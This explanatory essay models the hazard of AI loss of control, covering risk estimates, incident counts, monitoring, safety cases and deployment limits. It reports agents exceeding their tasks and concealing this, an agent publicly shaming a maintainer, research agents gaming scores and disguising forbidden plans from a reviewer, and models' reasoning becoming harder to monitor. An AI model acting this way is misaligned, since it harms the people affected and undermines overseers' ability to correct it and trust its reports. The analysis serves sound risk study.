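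*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model and adds estimates from the people who reviewed his report. Their median estimate of the risk is 9.15 percent. A curve fitted to their answers suggests that about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17 percent and a twentieth above 27 percent. The median excludes a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept his decomposition.

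Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an outcome look too unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's 2015 list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage, Trump's overall chance came to about 2 percent, but he won the nomination.

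Multiplying the chances of a chain of steps can give too low an estimate if the later chances aren't updated on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose alignment is either hard, in which case each of three bad steps has a 90 percent chance, or easy, in which case each has a 10 percent chance. If both cases are equally likely, each step on its own has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second step then has an 82 percent chance and, if that happens too, the third has an 89 percent chance. The correct answer is 36.5 percent, almost three times as high. A chain also leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one of its steps. Carlsmith's chain, for example, doesn't include people gradually handing over control to systems that never sought it.

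The bias can also make the estimate too high. An author may not think of every necessary step, and leaving one out amounts to treating it as certain. People who feel unsure may also choose a middling number for a far-fetched claim. If they say 30 percent where 1 percent would be right, that step alone makes the final answer 30 times too high. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* quotes a common doubt that such arguments are "a bit conjunctive" and often turn out wrong in unexpected ways.

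Nobody knows which bias is larger. The decomposition is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two people may both estimate the risk at 5 percent for different reasons, one because alignment looks easy and the other because governments look competent, so evidence about alignment should affect their estimates differently.

### What survival so far shows

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about these estimates. At a constant hazard rate of 6.2 percent a month, the chance of getting through four years would be 5 percent, so four years of survival are strong evidence only against constant rates above about 6 percent a month. Every estimate in the table is well below that except the AI Futures Project's, which applies to a takeoff that hadn't started when the forecasters made the estimate.

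Survival can also lower an estimate when nothing has become safer, as with the forecaster who was unsure whether models had passed a threshold. If half of all possible worlds have a hazard rate of 0.1 a month and the other half have none, the average starts at 0.05. After $t$ months without a catastrophe, the probability of living in a dangerous world is

$$\frac{e^{-0.1t}}{1 + e^{-0.1t}}.$$

After a year this is 23 percent, so the average rate has fallen to 0.023 a month.

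The fall is large only because a rate of 0.1 a month would probably have caused a catastrophe by then. If the dangerous worlds had Christiano's rate of 0.45 percent a month instead, a year of survival would lower the probability of living in one from 50 percent to 48.6 percent. The reassurance may also be temporary, because a much stronger model's hazard is unknown and surviving its predecessor shows little about it.

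Even the claim that no catastrophe has happened involves some judgement. AI Futures Project notes that a takeover would probably happen in many steps, each giving AI a little more power, so it is hard to say when the takeover becomes irreversible. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments could no longer intervene. An early marker, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

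### Counting smaller failures

Because there are no data on the catastrophe itself, researchers have looked at less serious failures, much as safety engineers study near misses. The best-known count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which has funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. For this count, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (*Scheming in the wild*, 2026) searched X for posts that mentioned AI along with words suggesting deception, misbehaviour or alarm, and kept only those with an image or a link to a chat. This gave about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420.

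Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts out of 9. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of covert or misaligned behaviour for which mundane explanations were less plausible. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. On 52 test posts, agreement between the model and the human consensus was slightly higher than agreement between the two human reviewers.

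The incidents were mostly minor. Of the 698, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the one that scored 8, a software maintainer rejected an agent's code and the agent published a blog post shaming him. The score mixes the seriousness of an incident with the strength of the evidence for it, so the drop in incidents at higher scores is a poor basis for estimating the frequency of something far worse.

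Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the five months, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI 1.3-fold, so people talking more about AI doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. But these comparisons measure talk and not use. A chatbot without access to anyone's files can't delete them, so if many users switched to agents that can, incidents could multiply without any change in how the agents behave. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

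$$I = n \times p \times r,$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks people give to AI agents, $p$ is the fraction that go wrong in the relevant way and $r$ is the fraction of those that someone notices and posts with a screenshot. If $n$ doubled and $r$ rose 2.45-fold, $I$ would rise 4.9-fold with no change in $p$. Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't separate the three, because they don't know how many tasks agents were doing.

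Later totals also make the trend less clear. The Russian magazine Профиль (2026) gives more than 1,600 incidents since the start of the year. Eastern Eye reports more than 300 in July 2026, almost twice the number in June, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) repeats the July figure. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already found about 300 in the month to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the count roughly halved by June and then doubled, which doesn't look like steady growth.

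Reporting bias probably also hides some of the most important cases. Users can post only what they notice, so successful deception goes uncounted. Failures inside AI companies may never be posted on X, and OpenAI found some of its most serious failures only by searching its own records months later.

The largest gap is between these failures and an irreversible one. If there are 300 incidents a month and the hazard rate is 0.45 percent a month, there is on average one irreversible loss of control for every 67,000 incidents. At Samotsvety's rate there is one for every million. The incident count is consistent with either ratio. Even if each incident had a 0.19 percent chance of becoming irreversible, there would be a 5 percent chance that none of 1,600 did. At 300 incidents a month, that would mean a hazard rate of 0.56 a month. The count therefore sets a much looser upper limit on the hazard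 rate than survival alone does. The ratio may also change as models become able to do more damage.

Grading incidents is probably more informative than counting them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in 5 its actions could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. In his lectures, Christiano compares the Hugging Face attack with a takeover attempt. He thinks it followed much the same course, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

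The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a five-level warning scale. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves Level 1 for signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, while Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. A level on this scale doesn't translate into a probability, but unlike a monthly total, it doesn't rise just because more people use AI agents. An agent that disabled its monitors would be stronger evidence of a rising hazard than another few hundred posts about coding assistants that ignored instructions.

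## Whether safety research can outpace rising capability

An obvious objection to the hazard argument is that safety research is advancing too. That is true, but the hazard rate depends on which advances faster. Let $U$ be the unprotected hazard, the monthly rate if developers had no way of making models safer, and let $S$ be safety knowledge, as in Gan's model. The hazard rate is then $\lambda = U e^{-S}$, and it falls only when

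$$\frac{dS}{dt} > \frac{d \ln U}{dt}.$$

In words, safety knowledge has to grow faster than the logarithm of the unprotected hazard.

Suppose rising capability multiplies the unprotected hazard by ten in a year, which adds 2.3 to its natural logarithm. Each halving of the hazard adds 0.69 to $S$, so safety researchers would have to halve it 3.3 times that year, or about once every 16 weeks, to hold the rate level. With only two halvings, the rate would still rise 2.5-fold. Gan's assumed yield for ordinary safety research is equivalent to about one and a half halvings a year. That would be enough if the unprotected hazard doubled every year, but far too little if it grew tenfold. Nobody knows the real multiple, so people who agree on how effective safety research is can still disagree about whether it is keeping up.

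### How much safety comes with compute

Safety progress depends partly on compute. Some of it comes from rising capability, because a model that understands instructions better makes fewer mistakes about what people want. Some safety work uses compute directly, or goes faster when stronger models help. The rest needs calendar time and human judgement, for example to decide what to test for.

Suppose each unit of capability $c$ adds $k$ to the logarithm of the unprotected hazard but also adds $a$ to safety knowledge, while work that depends only on the calendar adds $b$ a year. The hazard rate then falls only if

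$$(k-a)\,\frac{dc}{dt} < b.$$

Faster scaling does no harm if $a$ is at least as large as $k$, but there is a maximum safe speed if $a$ is smaller. In the tenfold example, if half of the necessary safety comes with capability, calendar work has to supply only 1.7 halvings a year to keep the hazard rate constant. But if capability then grows twice as fast while calendar work continues at the same pace, the hazard rate triples within a year.

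In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how much safety improves as a by-product of rising capability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then measured how closely the models' ranking on safety benchmarks followed that score. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
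|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervision | 78% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so the first four safety benchmarks measured little that ordinary tests didn't. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains on such benchmarks as progress in safety. The gains may still be real, but they belong in $a$, and counting them again as the result of safety research would exaggerate how fast $S$ is growing. Capability seemed to make results worse on the last two benchmarks, which measure what models tend to do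 rather than what they know. Tendencies matter more than knowledge for the active form of loss of control.

Those models are very old, and newer results on models' tendencies look better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol, running without production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

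So a more capable model doesn't have to behave worse. But OpenAI had also changed its training data and grading, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came with capability and how much came from safety work. Halving the rate of misbehaviour offsets only a doubling in the chance that an attempt succeeds, and Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor. OpenAI's decision to shelve the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, also suggests that the improvement may not last.

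Developers can also use compute directly for protection, for example by monitoring their models. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer with more chips can do more monitoring, though it could also use those chips to serve customers or train stronger models.

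### Automated safety researchers

If AI systems could do safety research themselves, much more of that research would scale with compute. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that they can. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

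For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the score for the other agents to build on. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed. It combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or using benchmark data. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

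The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always helped in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. In a further 30 runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

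This wasn't an equal contest, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as one. The human researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them, and they may not have been the strongest in the field. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably accounts for some of their lead. The study is better evidence that, where a good benchmark exists, developers can use agents to search for fixes cheaply and on a scale that people can't match.

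Another experiment is closer to what developers would need today's models to do, which is align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score in Petri audits to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger model.

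Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring. Working in groups may add to the problem. In another study, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

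### Failures that nobody has listed

The automated researchers worked on failures that people had already described. If such failures account for half of the hazard, eliminating them all would halve it, which in the tenfold example offsets less than four months of rising capability. If they account for 90 percent, eliminating them would offset one year. Any further reduction would require eliminating failures that no one has described yet.

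The tests on unseen benchmarks and larger models are encouraging, but they measured the same failure in a new setting. A fix that stops a small model from lying under pressure may do nothing about behaviour that only a much stronger model is capable of. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark for a failure, their agents have nothing to optimise. They also didn't test whether the fixes last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

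OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model trained for very long tasks. While a few staff were using it, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access. This is a reasonable way to learn from failures that tests miss, as long as people can recover from the first occurrence of each.

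Studying failures that appear only after days of work is also slower than the automated study, in which agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Observing such a failure even once may take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Much alignment research has no clear measure of success and is hard for people to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated researchers could therefore make systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. This is more serious than failing to find a solution, which the developer would know about, because an undetected error could lead the developer to go ahead with a dangerous model while confident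 that it is safe.

Even a small chance of such an error can greatly raise the expected hazard. Suppose a developer believes its safety work has cut the hazard a hundredfold, but there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw makes the work useless. The average hazard is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 of the unprotected level, about 11 times what the developer believes. More research of the same kind would barely reduce it, because nearly all the remaining hazard comes from the possible flaw.

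### Looking inside models and reading their reasoning

Developers might catch unlisted failures earlier if they could see what a model is computing as well as what it does. Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, has produced some practical tools. In the automated study, agents working on jailbreaks combined extra safety training with edits to the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that affects whether it refuses a request. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers that inspect its models' internal activity at every generated token and pass possible problems to automated investigators.

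These tools help most with behaviour that researchers already know to look for. Finding an entirely new kind of misalignment would probably require reading a model's goals directly, which neither tool does.

Two other findings count against the objection. Weaker models succeed less often at supervising a stronger one as the gap in ability grows. OpenAI also says that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, though it bases this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

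In both cases, rising capability weakens protection that developers already have, and research has to replace what is lost before it can lower the hazard further. Interpretability doesn't seem ready to do this. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, quoted in The Stack, wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now". According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds in November 2026, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

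Lower monitorability also makes apparent improvements in behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose a monitor used to catch 90 percent of serious misbehaviour and now catches 75 percent. If the number of flags has halved over the same period, misbehaviour has fallen by 40 percent, not 50. The correction is small here but would grow if monitorability kept falling.

### Safety cases

If no single test can establish that a model is safe, a developer can still set out all its evidence as an argument that others can attack. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on three kinds of argument, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explain:

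- The model lacks the ability to cause the harm.
- Safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability.
- The model is unlikely to attempt it.

Scaling first undermines the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do serious harm. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, for example, it could no longer argue that the model was unable to break into well-protected systems. Arguments from safeguards depend partly on monitoring, which may be getting harder. Arguments about what a model will attempt depend on tests that the model might recognise as tests.

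OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Among the details reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean up training data, avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models recognise tests. They should also attack their own test environments to find gaps and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. Monitoring should be able to pause the run automatically if it raises a priority alert.

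The proposal also covers how a company makes the decision. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must write a dissent report looking for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Training pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Rules like these might have made OpenAI act on the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

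The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, though, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI also describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November it had made them part of its process, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow releases. That delay may be one of their main benefits. Writing a safety case doesn't itself make a model safer, but a developer that waits when the case is weak slows the growth of the unprotected hazard and gives safety research more time.

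A safety case also needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. Stelling and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They also found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies mostly described open research questions instead.

### What it would take to measure safety research

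Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Benchmark scores can't simply be converted into reductions in hazard. Nobody has shown, for example, that the hazard is proportional to the failures remaining on a deception benchmark. If it were, closing 85 percent of the gap on that benchmark would halve the hazard 2.7 times.

A better measurement would count something closer to the catastrophe, such as serious attempts to escape human control. Researchers would compare versions of the same model with and without a safety method, in tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests. Suppose the version without the method makes such attempts in 40 of every 100,000 runs and the version with it in 10. The method has cut the rate to a quarter and so added ln 4, or about 1.39, to $S$, provided that the remaining attempts are no more likely to succeed.

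They would then have to apply the same method, unchanged, to the next generation of models. If the method reduces attempts only from 40 to 20, half of the safety knowledge has carried over. This would measure how much safety knowledge carries over between generations, which Gan had to assume.

To test whether safety methods reduce unknown failures, researchers could hide a whole category of failure from the people or agents developing the methods and see whether it becomes rarer anyway. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark for each failure but told the agents which failure to fix. They suggest training a model on the records of past generations to predict which failures the next generation will have. Developers could then check the predictions and estimate how much their lists of known failures miss.

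All of this takes much more testing when failures are rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that attempts occur in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, researchers need about 30,000 runs without a single attempt. That is feasible for short conversations, but if each run lasts a day, the runs add up to 82 years of agent time, and a developer could finish sooner only by running many agents at once. Researchers would also have to estimate how often attempts would succeed.

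## How limits on deployment change the hazard

Safety research tries to make each run of a model less dangerous. Developers can also lower the hazard by limiting how many runs there are and what the model can reach during them. Another objection to the hazard argument is therefore that capability can keep growing without the danger growing, as long as people are slow or careful about what they let AI systems do.

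*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for this. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change the world. A model that is excellent at finance has no power over a bank until the bank lets it trade. So people could prevent much of the danger by limiting the power they give models, even if nobody slows capability growth.

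They also expect the handover to be slow. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* separate the invention of a method (such as language models), the products built on it (such as an AI code editor) and the spread of those products through society. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around the motors. Adoption is usually even slower where mistakes can kill people.

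Slow adoption should also filter out bad systems. A company is unlikely to trust an AI system with its most important decisions before the system has done well on minor ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to show up while the stakes are low. This is probably the weakest step in their argument, because an agent that seeks power only when it is likely to succeed would do well on the minor decisions.

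Finally, they argue that companies can control an AI without isolating it or having a person approve every action. Companies can audit and monitor the system, install automatic cut-offs and give it only the permissions its task needs. Engineers already use such safeguards elsewhere, and most work even if no one knows the AI's goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a May 2025 post that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, the hazard can't suddenly appear just because a model reaches a certain level of capability, since the danger depends on deployment.

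They defended the thesis again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), and found it strange that people had warmed to it because GPT-5 disappointed them. Two months later they wrote an essay on common ground with forecasters from the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. This makes the thesis depend partly on timing, but doesn't retract it.

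*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, disputes predictions that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Persuasion matters more for limits on deployment, because a very persuasive system could talk people into giving it power.

The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the attack. Ordinary safeguards may therefore work well, but only where developers use them.

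### Exposure times failure rate

The objection is easier to assess with the hazard rate written as

$$\lambda = E \times f,$$

where $E$ is exposure, the number of hours that AI agents run each month, and $f$ is the chance per agent-hour of a failure that humans can't reverse. Limits on deployment can lower either one.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. With about 730 hours in a month, that is 21.9 million agent-hours. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one agent-hour in a billion leads to an irreversible loss of control. Then

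$$\lambda = 21{,}900{,}000 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.022$$

a month, or a 23 percent probability of catastrophe within a year. Even a standard as strict as aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour would therefore be far too loose for this many agents. Confirming it with 95 percent confidence would also take about three billion agent-hours without a catastrophe, or more than 11 years on that platform.

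But agents differ in which systems they can access. Suppose Anthropic moved 90 percent of them into environments without internet access, and this made their failures 100 times less likely to become irreversible. The hazard rate would fall from 0.022 to 0.0024 a month, enough to offset a ninefold rise in the failure rate.

Raj reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action these agents take before it happens, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That comes to at least 21,000 blocks, though there is no reason to think many were escape attempts. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person, so almost all of the checking is automated.

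### Copies can fail together

Many agents may be copies of the same model, with the same weights and so the same weaknesses. They can also act together, as hundreds did in July. Multiplying exposure by one failure rate doesn't account for this, because it treats each agent-hour as an independent risk.

Suppose each agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 hours, and a catastrophe requires 1,000 agents to do so in the same hour. If 30,000 agents fail independently, about 30 break a rule in a typical hour, and 1,000 practically never do. Now suppose that once every ten years, on average, a message or a change in instructions causes nearly all the agents to break a rule in the same hour. The hazard rate is then 1/120 per month, or about 0.8 percent. Yet these events raise the average rate of rule-breaking by only about 1 percent, so researchers who measured agents one at a time would hardly notice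 the increase.

Whether shared weaknesses make a catastrophe more likely depends on how many agents have to fail to cause one. If one agent's failure were enough, shared weaknesses would be safer, because failures would come in clusters with long gaps between them. But a catastrophe that takes many agents seems more realistic, at least while people can still stop a single one.

Which limits are useful depends on whether agents fail independently or together. Halving the number of agents halves the hazard if they fail independently, but does little if one message could make all the remaining ones fail. In that case, it would probably help more to stop agents from communicating, use several different models, or give groups of agents separate permissions. Monitors can also fail together. If two independent monitors each miss one bad action in 1,000, both miss the same action only once in a million.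 If they are copies of one model, they may miss the same actions, in which case the second adds little.

### Use inside AI companies

Restrictions on customers don't cover the agents that developers run themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as to release. Internal use also begins before release, so the first exposure to a new capability usually happens inside the company that built it.

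AI diffuses quickly within these companies. A software company can give a new model access to its code without first rebuilding a factory. According to Raj, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

People don't yet use all the autonomy that existing models could handle, a gap Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it also means that exposure can grow without a new model, so a pause in training would not stop that growth. Inside Anthropic, the average number of times a person intervened in a coding session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted stretches of work went from under 25 minutes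 to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

Developers can limit internal use too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused runs on its research clusters in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one. It says its new security requirements have delayed research and cost a great deal. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it.

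Measures like these reduce both $E$ and $f$, but outsiders can rarely tell by how much. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of Astra shows how a developer can sell a model while withholding some of its abilities. After rating the model Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI let a small group of testers use it for advanced security work. It planned to extend this access to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers would get a version with stricter safeguards, which the company expected to hinder some legitimate work.

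In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if refusals were the only defence, an attacker with ten independent tries, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, would still have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses automated classifiers and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

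OpenAI has a commercial reason to widen access. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. On 5 November, only two months after the restrictions on Astra, OpenAI announced a specialised model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the company says this model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI first offered it to a limited number of customers in a programme for offensive security testing.

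Such limits mainly defend against misuse. They also lower the hazard from the model's own behaviour, because fewer runs combine advanced abilities with outside access. But they don't remove those abilities from the copies that OpenAI uses internally.

### Why restrictions expire

A restriction on a closed model matters less once an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

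The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily train for, and suggests that the public ones underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two. The lag would then be nearly eight months, though this may be an overestimate because some companies that host open models may run them badly. AISI's estimate for hacking is similar, at four to seven months. On these figures, restricting a closed model delays open access to comparable capabilities by less than a year.

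*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient chips and algorithms. More developers can afford a given capability, which the paper calls the access effect. The biggest spenders also get more capability from the same budget, which it calls the performance effect.

Suppose training efficiency triples every year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $111 million in two years and $12 million in four, which would let many more organisations build it. A developer that still spends $1 billion will have 81 times as much effective compute after four years. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, this developer and one with a smaller constant budget will gain the same amount of capability, and the gap between them will stay constant.

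Pilz, Heim and Brown infer that the largest spenders will probably discover dangerous capabilities first, and that they can use their lead to warn others and prepare defences. The lead is less useful if performance has a ceiling, because smaller developers can then catch up.

Whether a restriction gives lasting protection depends on what makes a capability dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous once it can defeat today's defences, a restriction only postpones the danger. If it is dangerous only when it can defeat defenders who use better models, those defenders could stay ahead even after the weaker model becomes public. But if every defender had to wait as long as the public for access, the frontier developer's lead wouldn't protect anyone else. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers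 who use open models with the safeguards removed.

### Losing control gradually

Limits on access are designed for AI systems that misbehave, or for people who misuse them. Humans could also lose control by relying more and more on systems that mostly do their jobs well.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

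*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a different mechanism. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, for example, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial precedent, because their rulers depend less on the public's cooperation.

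Laws and votes could in principle correct this loss of control. But AI's influence in one area can weaken the correction in another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their money to shape policy. Competition is enough to make each company or government hand over a little more control to AI, even if no AI system seeks power.

Suppose a serious shock hits society once every ten years on average, and the chance that people can't regain control afterwards rises steadily from 1 to 20 percent over 20 years because they rely more on AI. The hazard rate then rises from about 0.008 to 0.17 percent a month, and the probability of catastrophe over the 20 years is 19 percent, even if AI capability stays fixed. There might still be a tipping point, but it would depend on how much people rely on AI rather than on how capable it is.

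These numbers are invented, and the evidence for the gradual route is much thinner than the evidence that AI agents can break into computers. People have also changed how they use harmful technologies before, and AI systems that reliably served their users could help them notice what they were losing. Slow diffusion gives people more time to respond, but they still might not. A company's AI would serve the company, which may gain from relying on it even if everyone would be better off with less reliance.

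### Raising the threshold with better defences

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to keeping powerful models in a few hands. They argue that limits on the spread of these models would be hard to enforce and would leave society exposed whenever one model leaked. A resilient society can absorb harm and recover from it, no matter whose model caused it. Resilience changes the hazard by raising the capability at which a failure becomes irreversible.

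Suppose a programme of defensive work raises the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous by 6 points on Epoch's index. If capability grows by 18 points a year, the programme delays the danger by four months. To keep the danger away permanently, defensive work would have to raise that level by 18 points every year.

AI can do some of this work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes using models to find and patch critical flaws in browsers, network infrastructure and operating systems. GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of press reports, it also prepared patches for 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, in a search that cost $1.2 million. That is only about $1,300 per possible flaw.

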